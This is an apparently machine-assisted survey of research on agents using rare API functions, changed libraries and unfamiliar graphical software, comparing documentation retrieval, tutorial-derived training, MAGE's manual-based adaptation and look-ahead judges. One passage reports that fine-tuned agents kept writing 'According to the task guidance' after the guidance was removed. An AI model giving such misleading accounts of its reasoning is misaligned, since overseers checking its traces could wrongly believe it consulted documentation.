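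Their definitions also create some of the gap between encoded and known facts, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoded but all four questions to count as known. Requiring all four probably also widens the difference between rare and popular facts, since failing one question is enough to fail overall. And a fact from a little-read Wikipedia page isn't very rare in training text, because developers value Wikipedia and other sites copy it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looks for harder facts in the text that data filters normally reject, because the best models now mostly agree on common ones. A setting in an obscure program may be more like those harder facts, and a model could easily have failed to store it at all.

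### CloudAPIBench

Programmers use a cloud service through its application programming interface, or API, a set of functions that their code can call. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that use functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud APIs. Each task gives the model a few lines of setup and a comment such as "Mark blobs or snapshots for deletion", and the model has to write the next call.

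To measure how common each function is, Jain and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They kept only files that import the relevant library or have the provider's name in their path, then counted every definition or call that used the function's name. They classed functions with 0 to 10 occurrences as rare, those with 11 to 100 as intermediate, and the rest as common. They admit that the counts are noisy, since functions with the same name in two services could share a count, for example.

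A call counted as valid if it used the right function name, supplied every required argument and added none that the function doesn't accept. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, wrote valid calls for 93.66% of tasks with common functions and 38.58% of tasks with rare ones. Just over half of its failures on rare functions were calls to functions that don't exist, and another third were calls to the right function with the wrong arguments.

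The invented names were often sensible. When asked for the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment", Google's CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, but the real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Function names, like menu locations, are hard to infer because they mix convention with arbitrary detail.

Jain and colleagues then added documentation. The model wrote a call, a keyword search used it to find a matching page, and the model tried again with that page in its input. They set the search to include the right page only half the time. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage of valid calls.

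| Use of documentation | Common functions | Middle | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Selectively | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

With retrieval always on, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 47.94% for rare functions but fell by 39.02 points for common ones. It was close to 50% at every level of frequency, about the same as the accuracy of the search itself. GPT-4o seems to have called whichever function the retrieved page described, possibly because the prompt told it to use the page as a reference.

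In the selective version, Jain and colleagues' system retrieved a page only if the function in the first attempt wasn't in an index of real functions, or if the model gave any token in the function's name a probability below 0.8, which they took as a sign of low confidence. With GPT-4o, the system retrieved a page for 3.41% of tasks with common functions and 50.56% of those with rare ones. The model's overall score was 8.20 points higher than with no documentation. It also did better on rare functions than with constant retrieval, presumably because it could already call some of them correctly and a wrong page could no longer spoil those calls.

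Checking against the index catches functions that the model invents with high confidence, which a confidence score alone would miss. This works only because someone has already listed every valid function. An agent in a graphical program usually has no such list, although it can at least see when a menu entry is missing.

Documentation looks far more useful when the search always finds the right function. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, averaged 41.80% without help and 86.82% when given the right function's name and arguments, which is 20 points above GPT-4o without documentation. Giving it the full help page raised the score only to 88.75% and used 13 times as many tokens. However, the test checked those same arguments, so the model could copy much of the answer. When searches were less accurate, retrieval hurt StarCoder2-3B's calls to common functions unless it found the right page more than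 80% of the time.

### Uncommon, new and changed libraries

Newer studies mostly run the code instead of checking its form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, chose four Python libraries that each appear in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with 5.3 million for Pandas, a popular library for data tables. For each of 1,017 functions, the models saw a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to supply the missing call. Documentation raised their scores by 83% to 220%.

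The code examples in the documentation helped most. According to *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), removing them cut accuracy in this study from 66–82% to 22–39%. But Chen and colleagues built their tasks from those same examples, so in the main tests the right page contained the missing line. They did this to find the upper limit of what retrieval could do. In this study and CloudAPIBench, the most useful part of the documentation was the part closest to what the test scored, so neither result settles what a help page should contain.

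*GitChameleon 2.0* tests whether a model can write code for a specific version of a library. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) based its 328 problems on changes in 26 Python libraries released between 2014 and 2023. One problem is to draw a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini used the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

Most of the models had probably been trained on these versions, so the difficulty was choosing between them. The best commercial models of the time passed 48–51% of the problems, and functions new to a version were the hardest. Documentation raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, while giving it the error from a failed test and letting it try again raised the rate to 63.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a test also reveals something about the required answer, but it suggests that feedback can help as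 much as documentation when the model has already partly learned the function.

Models have more trouble with changes made after their training. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, in which accuracy fell for recent versions that training text barely covered. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 270 Python library changes from after December 2023 on 11 models trained before then. When the models were given only a short note describing the change, 74.64% of their programs used the new function or argument, and 42.55% of those ran. When they were also given documentation, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all programs that both used the change and ran therefore rose from about 32% to 62%, estimated by multiplying the averages.

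The models had more trouble with modified functions than with new ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more with what the model remembers. Among GPT-4o mini's programs that adopted a modification, adding documentation to the note lowered the share that ran from 78% to 70%. Asking the models to check their own code against the documentation fixed some of these failures.

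Even correct instructions for an unfamiliar library can leave most tasks unsolved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, used two libraries released in 2024 as stand-ins for private software and chose models that had probably never seen the versions in the test. On one library, supplying the specification of every function that a task required raised DeepSeek-V3 from 29.95% to 39.04% and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 35.88% to 44.22%. (The starting scores are this high partly because some tasks don't need the library.)

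In one failure, a smaller model had in its input the specifications of a multiplication function and of the function that converts ordinary data into the required type. It called the multiplication function without converting the data first, so it failed to combine the steps even though it had the right documentation. An agent could make the same mistake after finding a perfect help page, though newer models may make it less often.

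Some recent models still make mistakes when well-known software changes. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. Three of the program's import statements, the lines that load parts of a library, didn't work in the current version because LangChain's developers had moved those parts.

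Of the 100 programs the researchers collected from other models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, 84 had at least one import problem. Imports from the wrong location made up 40.8% of the problems, while some of the rest, such as unused imports, were harmless. A system that combined retrieved documentation with automatic checking cut library errors by 38.1% to 54.6% across five models, including GPT-5. The documentation and the checking both contributed to the reduction.

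### Other explanations for the pattern

None of these software studies deleted documents and retrained the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did, so rare functions could be harder for reasons unrelated to training. A function that few people use may have a vague name, a thin help page or an awkward set of arguments. Jain and colleagues balanced the number of required arguments within each frequency group, which deals with the last of these. But they had a model write the task comments from the official descriptions, so a poor description could also produce an unclear task.

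Another problem is that OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4o was trained on, so Jain and colleagues assumed that The Stack v2 was similar enough. The trivia work gives this some support. Ranking questions by number of relevant documents produced much the same order in five separate collections of text, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The order may well carry over to private data, but the counts don't, so a function that appears five times in The Stack v2 could appear fifty times in GPT-4o's training data.

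Frequency may not predict errors when it is counted in the wrong kind of text. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) counted how often medical concepts appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and found a correlation of only −0.04 with how often models invented identification codes for them. Doctors usually write a condition's name rather than its code, so a common condition could still have a code that rarely appears in the models' training data.

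Finally, a valid call doesn't show that the job was done correctly. A request to delete the wrong file would count as valid in CloudAPIBench if its arguments had the right names. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a stricter test, VersionExec, which runs each program under an old and a new version of a library and drops any task whose solution works in both. However, its tasks are still pieces of code rather than complete jobs.

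Most procedures also have several steps. If a job needed three calls and GPT-4o's chances on each were independent, all three would be valid 82% of the time with common functions and 6% with rare ones. An agent that can see an error and try again should do better. In graphical software, an agent would also have to click in the right place, and counts of training documents don't measure that ability.

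## Training experiments: putting manuals and tutorials into the weights

If a model's training text neglects some functions, a developer could add material that covers them. By the earlier estimate, even a small model could easily store one program's manual. But an agent that can recite a manual may still fail to click through the steps, so most researchers train agents on trajectories, which record each screen in a task and the action that followed. Paying people to record trajectories is expensive. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one collection of 22,000 tasks took six months and cost more than $32,000. Web tutorials are a free source of much the same information, provided they can be converted into trajectories.

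### From tutorials to trajectories

In *TongUI*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) converted tutorials into a million trajectories covering more than 280 applications. They searched YouTube, WikiHow and similar sites for program names combined with common tasks. For each video, speech recognition transcribed the narration, and a language model extracted the task and a rough description of each step. Software then selected the frames where the picture changed noticeably.

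At this stage, a tutorial on line spacing in Word is a few screenshots with notes such as "click on the icon", but without coordinates. Zhang and colleagues gave each screenshot and its note to an existing agent, UI-TARS, which produced an action with coordinates, such as a click 44% of the way across the screen and 16% of the way down. Where it produced nothing usable, they cut the trajectory in two, which is partly why most trajectories have only one to three steps. After removing duplicates, irrelevant material and low-quality examples, they kept a third of the data. They then fine-tuned (further trained) open models to predict each action from the task and the screens so far.

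The guessed clicks are a weak point, because the model learns the wrong ones along with the right ones. Song and colleagues instead trained a model to predict an action from the screens before and after it. Their training data was 600,000 pairs of screens with a known action in between, collected by a program acting at random on web pages. The model got the action and its details right 91.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for TongUI's method. They applied both methods to the same 53,125 YouTube videos and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the results. The table gives success rates on OSWorld and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows.

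| Model and benchmark | No extra training | TongUI-style labels | Watch and Learn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

Training on the less accurate labels made UI-TARS-1.5 worse. In this test the same model had produced those labels, so it was partly being trained on its own mistakes.

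*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to turn 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps. A model trained on these steps and then on human demonstrations completed 15.8% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 9.3% for a model trained only on the demonstrations. Reviewers judged only 65.8% of a sample of the inferred actions correct, so noisy labels can still help a weak model.

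### Popular programs and general skills

None of these tests isolates rare functions. Song and colleagues chose their 69 applications partly because they were widely used and had many YouTube tutorials. They report the largest gains in programs with many specialized tutorials, such as Chrome, GIMP and the media player VLC. That is encouraging for documented functions, but it suggests that training on tutorials is likely to help least where tutorials are scarce. A direct test would count the tutorials for each function, or remove some of them and retrain, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia.

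Much of the improvement probably comes from general skills instead. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, a 2026 comparison of training and retrieval, warns that training on examples can mix new knowledge with practice at the task's format. In TongUI's results on Mind2Web, a set of recorded website tasks, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 0.4% of steps right when the tasks were new but the websites were not. A version trained, judging by its name, on the older ShowUI dataset got 39.7%, and the TongUI version got 48.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training on interface data of any kind.

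Lu and colleagues found something similar when they raised the limit from 20 steps to 50. The model without video training stayed at 9.3%, while the one with it rose from 14.1% to 15.8%. They suggest that long videos taught the model to keep going and recover from errors. Those skills are useful with a rare function, but they are different from knowing the function.

Research covers rare programs slightly better than rare functions. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, trained agents on tasks generated after the agents had explored each program. UI-TARS-1.5's score on KAlgebra, a niche mathematics program that it had probably never seen, rose from 10.8% to 28.0%. The same training also raised its score on Thunderbird, an email program, from 35.5% to 48.9%. The agent can't have learned Thunderbird's menus from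 KAlgebra, so at least some of what it learned was general.

These studies also don't settle whether training works better than retrieval. Song and colleagues gave untrained agents steps from relevant videos as examples, which added 1.6 to 3.0 points. Training added 3.8 and 11.1 points on OSWorld, but they didn't try both methods on the same model, and the models they trained were mostly weaker.

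### How MAGE trains an agent from a manual

*Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, by Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), does make that comparison. Their system, MAGE, uses a program's manual to create practice tasks for training and to write a plan when the agent gets a real task.

The manual was split into sections, and GPT-5.4 wrote up to two practice tasks for each suitable section, along with a step-by-step plan. Every task had to start from a blank document and produce a visible result. If a task needed existing data, such as a filled-in table, GPT-5.4 also wrote a setup task for the agent to do first. People who checked 150 of the tasks judged 93% useful and 84% feasible.

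The agent then attempted each task several times with the plan in its input. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attempt succeeded, using the task and the last five screenshots. On 114 OSWorld tasks, its judgments matched the official checks 80% of the time, so perhaps one in five training attempts was graded incorrectly.

The final stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Yoon and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task with one another. If attempt $k$ receives reward $R_k$, its advantage is

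$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Suppose an agent succeeds twice in five attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of 1.22 and each failure −0.82. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behavior. MAGE adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for finishing in fewer steps.

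If all five attempts at a task fail, the rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem for obscure functions, because the agent may never find the right dialog. MAGE includes the plan during practice to make at least one success more likely.

The agent practices only a small part of the manual. To keep training manageable, the researchers used a sample of the generated tasks: 228 for LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program whose manual has 536 sections, and 100 for GIMP, whose manual has 1,870. The GIMP practice tasks therefore covered at most about 5% of the manual's sections. The agent can get information from the remaining sections only when it is given a real task. An embedding model then finds the five most similar sections of the manual, and a separate planning model reads them along with the task and the first screenshot. The planning model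 writes one plan, which stays in the agent's input until the task ends.

### Testing the comparison on Calc

The main comparison uses UI-TARS-1.5 and OSWorld's 47 Calc tasks. Yoon and colleagues tried training and planning separately and together, then varied what the planner read.

| Agent | Plan at run time | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 14.47% | 5 |
| Trained | None | 14.89% | 1 |
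| Original | From the five best-matching sections | 25.53% | 1 |
| Trained | From the five best-matching sections | 34.04% | 5 |
| Trained | From five random sections | 27.66% | 1 |
| Trained | From sections ranked 6th to 10th | 14.89% | 1 |
| Trained | From a 2010 manual instead of the 2021 one | 25.53% | 1 |

The single-component results are only weak evidence that training alone has no effect and that retrieval produces most of the gain, because each version was run once and this agent's results vary a lot. The original agent's five runs had a standard deviation of 6.45 points, or about three tasks. Training alone could plausibly have helped or hurt by several points without this showing in a single run. The gain of 11.06 points from planning alone is larger but still amounts to only about five tasks.

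The training-only agent was also at a disadvantage because it had practiced with plans in its input and then took the test without them. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of mismatch. The researchers collected successful runs by agents given written instructions, then trained models on those runs with or without the instructions in the input. Both versions took the test without instructions. Removing the instructions during training raised success by 3.8 to 8.0 points in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On Calc, a difference of that size would be two to four tasks.

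The mismatch may not be the whole explanation. In the same study, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the instructions visible still improved from 39.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In *SKILL0* (2026), which gradually withdraws written instructions during reinforcement learning, a small model finally scored 87.9% on ALFWorld without them and 86.3% with them. Weights can evidently absorb instructions, but ALFWorld has six types of task, and an agent can practice all of them many times. A software manual describes far more procedures, and MAGE's agent practiced few of them.

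In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the trained models still cited the instructions after they were removed, using phrases like "According to the task guidance" in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Someone checking the agent's reasoning could easily mistake these phrases for evidence that it had consulted documentation. Excluding such sentences from the training targets reduced these citations by 72.5% to 94.6% without lowering success.

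The "retrieval" result in MAGE has a different problem because the planner also contributes its own knowledge. The planner has 27 billion parameters and the agent has 7 billion, so part of the gain may come from a larger model's advice. Yoon and colleagues give an example in which the original agent repeated the same three clicks 16 times, wasting 48 of its 50 allowed actions. MAGE's plan was to open Calc's Format Cells dialog with Ctrl+1, and the agent finished in five steps. When the planner wrote a plan without the manual, the agent opened the same dialog through the menus and finished in seven. The manual saved two steps, but the agent needed only a sensible plan to succeed.

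They didn't report results for plans without a manual across all 47 tasks, so the closest substitute is the test with random sections. The trained agent scored 14.89% with no plan, 27.66% with a plan based on random sections and 34.04% with one based on relevant sections. About two thirds of the gain remained when the planner read arbitrary parts of the manual, though these may still contain useful hints about Calc. Sections ranked 6th to 10th gave no gain at all, which suggests that relevance matters more, but there is no obvious reason other than chance why somewhat relevant sections would be worse than random ones. It would still be a mistake to credit the whole 11.06 points to retrieval.

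Training seems to help more when the agent has a plan. It added 8.51 points to the planning-only score but only 0.42 to the original score. If this difference isn't noise, the agent may have learned to carry out written steps in Calc better without remembering many of them. Training would then have improved grounding rather than parametric knowledge, and it would complement retrieval.

### Results on Slack and the cost per application

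MAGE's largest gains were on Slack, a workplace messaging program that several common agent benchmarks leave out. Yoon and colleagues wrote 30 Slack tasks without using the manual. The share of tasks completed rose from 26.67% to 49.33% for UI-TARS-1.5 and from 32.67% to 51.33% for EvoCUA, an agent with 8 billion parameters, which is about six or seven more tasks out of 30. Each percentage is an average of five runs, and the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

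Slack is well known, and the tasks include ordinary work such as messaging and managing channels. The result therefore suggests that manuals help more with programs that agents have seldom practiced on, but it isn't evidence that they help more with rarely used functions. Training and planning were also not tested separately on Slack, so much of the improvement could come from the planner. A model judged success here too, because OSWorld has no checking scripts for Slack.

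A better base model can matter more than adaptation. Across five OSWorld programs, MAGE raised EvoCUA's score from 47.54% to 53.67%, but the 32-billion-parameter version of EvoCUA scored 66.24% in one run without a manual. The best current models score even higher on OSWorld as a whole. For popular software, though not for private programs, these results suggest that better-trained models will need to look up less.

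The table shows what it cost to adapt UI-TARS-1.5 to one program on three Nvidia H100 processors.

| Program | Fees for GPT-5.4 | Practice attempts | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | $79.80 | 70.9 hours | 24.2 hours |
| GIMP | $28.95 | 26.6 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Slack | $15.99 | 33.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Average of five programs | $37.83 | 36.7 hours | 9.9 hours |

The average is about 47 hours, or 140 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would add roughly $280 to the fees. This is affordable for a company that uses one program every day, but much less attractive for someone who needs one obscure function once. The adaptation is also specific to one model, so the researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA separately, whereas both could use the same manual.

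### Upkeep after an interface update

Software updates can make some of this training out of date. *MAGNET* (2026) distinguishes changes in appearance, such as a new icon for the same function, from changes in workflow, where the steps differ. If a button gets a new icon but keeps its name, a written instruction can still work, though an agent trained on the old icon might miss the button. If the workflow changes, both the manual and what the agent learned in training can be wrong.

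The two tutorial projects handled old interfaces in opposite ways. Lu and colleagues excluded videos more than five years old, while Zhang and colleagues kept tutorials from different periods, hoping that varied layouts would help the model generalize. However, Zhang's team trained the model only once and left continual learning for later work.

Xue and colleagues tested how updates and other changes affect agents by moving them to older and newer versions of LibreOffice, from Linux to Windows, and to a lower screen resolution. Success fell by as much as 51% relative to the original score. Three further rounds of training on Calc then raised scores in the changed settings by up to 145%. These percentages are large partly because the scores were low to begin with, as the two original agents completed only 6.5% and 15.3% of the standard Calc tasks.

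Retraining can also weaken what an agent learned earlier. *CGL* (2026) treats this trade-off between learning new interfaces and keeping old skills as the central problem for agents that have to keep up with updates. Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. Their agents stayed above their original scores on programs they had already practiced, but lost some of the gains. UI-TARS-1.5 originally scored 31.1% on Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program, and 40.7% after training on it. Further training on KAlgebra and then Calc lowered the score to 33.9%.

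Replacing a document is much simpler because the weights can stay as they are, though someone has to write the new version and the retrieval system has to index it. MAGE gives a rough idea of the benefit. With the same trained agent, switching from the 2010 Calc manual to the 2021 one raised success from 25.53% to 34.04%, a gain of four tasks. Even the old manual gave a higher score than no plan, though random sections of the newer manual did about as well.

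Faster weight updates may narrow this difference. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a separate network to read a document once and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the main model. *Internalizer* (2026) does this for very large models and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and no document in its input, the main model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens when given the preceding ones, about 22 points more than without the adapter. When the software changes, a developer could presumably generate a new adapter from the new page instead of repeating days of practice.

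Predicting a manual's text is very different from operating the software, though, and the GIMP manual is roughly 180 times too long for one such adapter. A system that split the manual across many adapters would have to choose the right one for each request, so it would still have much of retrieval's search problem.

Developers also need to know when a model has learned enough to do without the document. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a document may add almost nothing to the model's score either because the model no longer needs it or because the model can't do the task even with it. They tested a published rule that uses the improvement in score to decide when to discard instructions, with one task for each set of instructions. The rule discarded more than half of the instructions for tasks the model couldn't do with or without them.

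## Controlled tests in graphical software: supplying a tutorial

A simple way to measure how much instructions help is to give an agent the right ones and count how many more tasks it completes. The agent doesn't have to search for them, so a bad query can't explain a poor result. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using 529 tasks, each paired with its own tutorial.

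### One tutorial per task

The tests used 360 everyday tasks from OSWorld and 169 from ScienceBoard, a benchmark built on six scientific programs. These are Celestia, which simulates space; ChimeraX, which displays molecules; GRASS GIS, which processes geographic data; KAlgebra; Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs; and TeXstudio, an editor for scientific documents. The models are all from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number at the end of each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

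At each step the model describes its next action in words, such as "click the red button", and a separate grounding model finds the place on the screen to carry it out. The grounding model isn't given the tutorial, so the tutorial can help only by improving the action that the first model describes.

Each agent attempted the tasks with and without the tutorial in its input, and everything else stayed the same. The agents had up to 50 steps on OSWorld, while the limit on ScienceBoard varied by task and was sometimes as low as five. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

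| Model and benchmark | No tutorial | Tutorial | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, OSWorld | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ScienceBoard | 14.8% | 36.1% | 21.3 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceBoard | 29.0% | 44.2% | 15.2 | 21% |

Stronger models gained less from the tutorials on OSWorld, partly because they had fewer failures left to fix. The tutorials also removed a smaller share of those failures. Qwen3.8-27B completed nine more of the 360 tasks with tutorials. It is newer than Qwen3-VL-32B and has fewer parameters, so better training, rather than greater size, seems to have reduced the need for instructions.

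Whether a tutorial or extra steps helped more depended on the model. With a limit of 15 steps and no tutorial, Qwen3.8-27B completed 57.4% of the OSWorld tasks. A tutorial raised this to 60.7%, while a limit of 50 steps raised it to 65.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 29.0%. A tutorial raised its score to 40.6%, but the higher step limit raised it only to 34.5%. The stronger model seems better at using extra attempts to work things out, though some tasks may need more than 15 steps.

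On the scientific software, even Qwen3.8-27B gained 15.2 points, six times its gain on OSWorld. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training data covers these programs less well, although they didn't count how often the programs appear in any training text. Their explanation would fit the frequency studies.

The gains on ScienceBoard were uneven. With a tutorial, Qwen3.8-27B went from 46.2% to 79.6% on KAlgebra and from 56.3% to 79.3% on ChimeraX, but only from 27.5% to 29.4% on GRASS GIS. On TeXstudio, both it and Qwen3-VL-32B stayed at 12.5%, so the improvement was not consistent across all categories, as the researchers describe it.

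ScienceBoard's tasks aren't necessarily obscure. One of them, "Go to Neptune in Celestia", is among the most basic things a space simulator does. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about rarely used programs than about rarely used functions in popular ones.

### Judges and previews of the next screen

The study's main aim was to test another way of helping agents, by letting them look ahead. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, a world model predicted what the screen would show after each one, and a judge picked the most promising. The judge was the same Qwen model with a different prompt.

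Even without predictions, a judge was useful if the agent had a tutorial. For Qwen3-VL-32B on OSWorld, adding a judge raised success from 51.7% to 57.4% when the tutorial was available for both proposing and judging actions. Success was 55.4% when the tutorial was available only for proposing actions. When it was available only for judging them, success was 47.9%, barely above the 47.4% that the agent and judge achieved without a tutorial. The judge can choose only from the proposed actions, so the tutorial can't help it pick the right step if that step wasn't proposed.

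To find out the most that look-ahead could add, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the predictions with actual results. OSWorld tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can copy. At each step, they copied the machine once for each proposed action, carried out the action in that copy, let the agent continue for up to three steps in total, and showed the judge the resulting screenshots. The original machine then performed only the first action of the chosen sequence.

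With a tutorial, Qwen3-VL-32B scored between 57.5% and 58.0% with these true previews, depending on how far ahead they reached, and 57.4% without them. None of the models did significantly better with previews on either benchmark. Previews were more useful without a tutorial. Looking two steps ahead then raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 47.4% to 50.6%, although looking one step ahead didn't help.

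A true preview is a form of trial and error in which mistakes have no consequences. The result might therefore mean that trying an action reveals little that a good tutorial hasn't already explained. It might also mean that these judges couldn't use what they saw, in which case a better judge might gain more from the same previews. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, followed by failing to recognize which preview made progress.

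Previews did help in some cases where the tutorial had a gap. For the trip to Neptune, the tutorial listed three ways to travel after selecting the planet in a list: press G, double-click, or right-click and choose "Go to". Pressing G only made the list jump to Gonggong, another object in the solar system, because the tutorial left out a click that directs the keyboard to the 3D view. Without previews, the agent used up its five steps. With previews, it saw that only the right-click worked and finished in four. Across all Celestia tasks, looking two steps ahead raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 41.4% to 54.5%.

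### R-WoM and the missing comparison

These results cast doubt on the explanation for an earlier success. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model read retrieved documentation, write out the probable result of each candidate action, and rank the candidates by comparing those predictions. On 87 OSWorld tasks for which they could find instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% unaided and 38.5% with R-WoM.

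Nguyen and colleagues compared R-WoM with a judge that read the documentation but made no predictions, which Mei and colleagues hadn't done. With a tutorial available only to the judge, as in R-WoM, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 47.9% without predictions and 45.8% to 48.0% with them. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.5% without predictions and 32.6% to 36.9% with them, so predictions seem to have lowered the smallest model's score. The gains from R-WoM therefore probably came from the documentation and the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the system with a different set of actions and a new prediction prompt, and they tested it only on Qwen models.

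The predictions also use many more tokens. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed about 76 million input tokens with R-WoM, 34 million with documentation alone and 32 million with neither.

However, documentation alone barely helped the Claude models. With passages from the documentation added to the input, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 28.5% to 27.8%, and in a later test Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 59.1% to 60.4%. Search errors are unlikely to be the main reason, since the five passages the system supplied usually included the right one.

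The models could also use the documentation for planning. Mei and colleagues asked for complete plans for 40 tasks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare them with the official procedures. Without documentation, 65% of Claude's own plans matched, and with it 95% did. The sample is small and Claude was grading itself, but judging by the success rates, knowing the official steps wasn't enough to complete more tasks.

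The kind of text the agents received may explain the difference between these results and the larger gains for Qwen. Mei and colleagues supplied passages from general documentation, which an agent must adapt to the task. Most of the tutorials in the newer study came from a model that had seen the exact task.

### Who wrote the tutorials

Of the 360 OSWorld tasks, 110 came with a tutorial from the web. A person chose each one and followed it to confirm that it worked. For the other 250 tasks, and for all of ScienceBoard, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the tutorial. It received the task, a screenshot of the starting screen and the software version, and its prompt required it to run at least eight web searches. Nobody checked these tutorials before the agents used them.

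Such a tutorial can contain much more than documentation. Gemini was instructed not to solve the task, but it also had to write out any necessary formula, code or value in full, and give the exact command if the program had a command line. One ChimeraX task requires a scale bar of length 10 and thickness 4, and the tutorial's main instruction is to type `scalebar length 10 thickness 4`, which leaves the agent little to work out.

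Gemini could also declare a task impossible. OSWorld includes requests that the software can't fulfill, and an agent passes those tasks by reporting failure. If a tutorial began with "Infeasible", the agent's prompt required it to stop immediately. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from tasks declared infeasible. Even a few would matter for Qwen3.8-27B, whose total gain on OSWorld was nine tasks.

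As with the planner in MAGE, the measured gain therefore combines the benefit of looking something up with the benefit of advice from a second model. The study has no control in which Gemini writes tutorials without searching the web, which would be one way to separate the two.

It does have a partial substitute, because Gemini also wrote tutorials for the 110 tasks that already had one from the web. The same agent could therefore attempt these tasks with either kind of tutorial. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's success rates on them with 50 steps.

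| Agent | No tutorial | Web tutorial | Gemini's tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a judge | 63.8% | 68.7% | 74.7% |
| With a judge | 69.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |

Without a judge, the web tutorials added 4.9 points and Gemini's added 10.9. People wrote the web tutorials for a general audience, so a second model's planning can't explain those 4.9 points. By this measure, ordinary documentation accounts for a little under half of the gain from Gemini's tutorials. The other 6.0 points are a rough estimate of what Gemini added by fitting its instructions to the task and the screen.

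With a judge, though, both kinds of tutorial added about 5 points, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Scores also varied by about 1 to 4 points from run to run. The true split could easily be more or less favorable to documentation than these results suggest.

Web tutorials helped the strongest model very little. On the same 110 tasks and without a judge, they raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 55.9% to 61.5%, but Qwen3.8-27B only from 75.3% to 76.2%, a gain of about one task. The tasks are relatively easy, and each has at least one useful web page about it, so a well-trained model may already know the steps.

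One of the researchers compared 20 pairs of tutorials and preferred Gemini's in 17. Gemini usually named the objects on the screen and included final steps such as saving the file. Some of the web tutorials left out a necessary step, even though annotators had followed them successfully. For example, one task is to make the slide numbers in a presentation red, but the web tutorial never mentions Master View, where LibreOffice keeps that setting. The annotator presumably filled the gap without noticing. Gemini made similar mistakes. Its tutorial on raising the maximum volume in VLC left out restarting the program, a step the web tutorial included.

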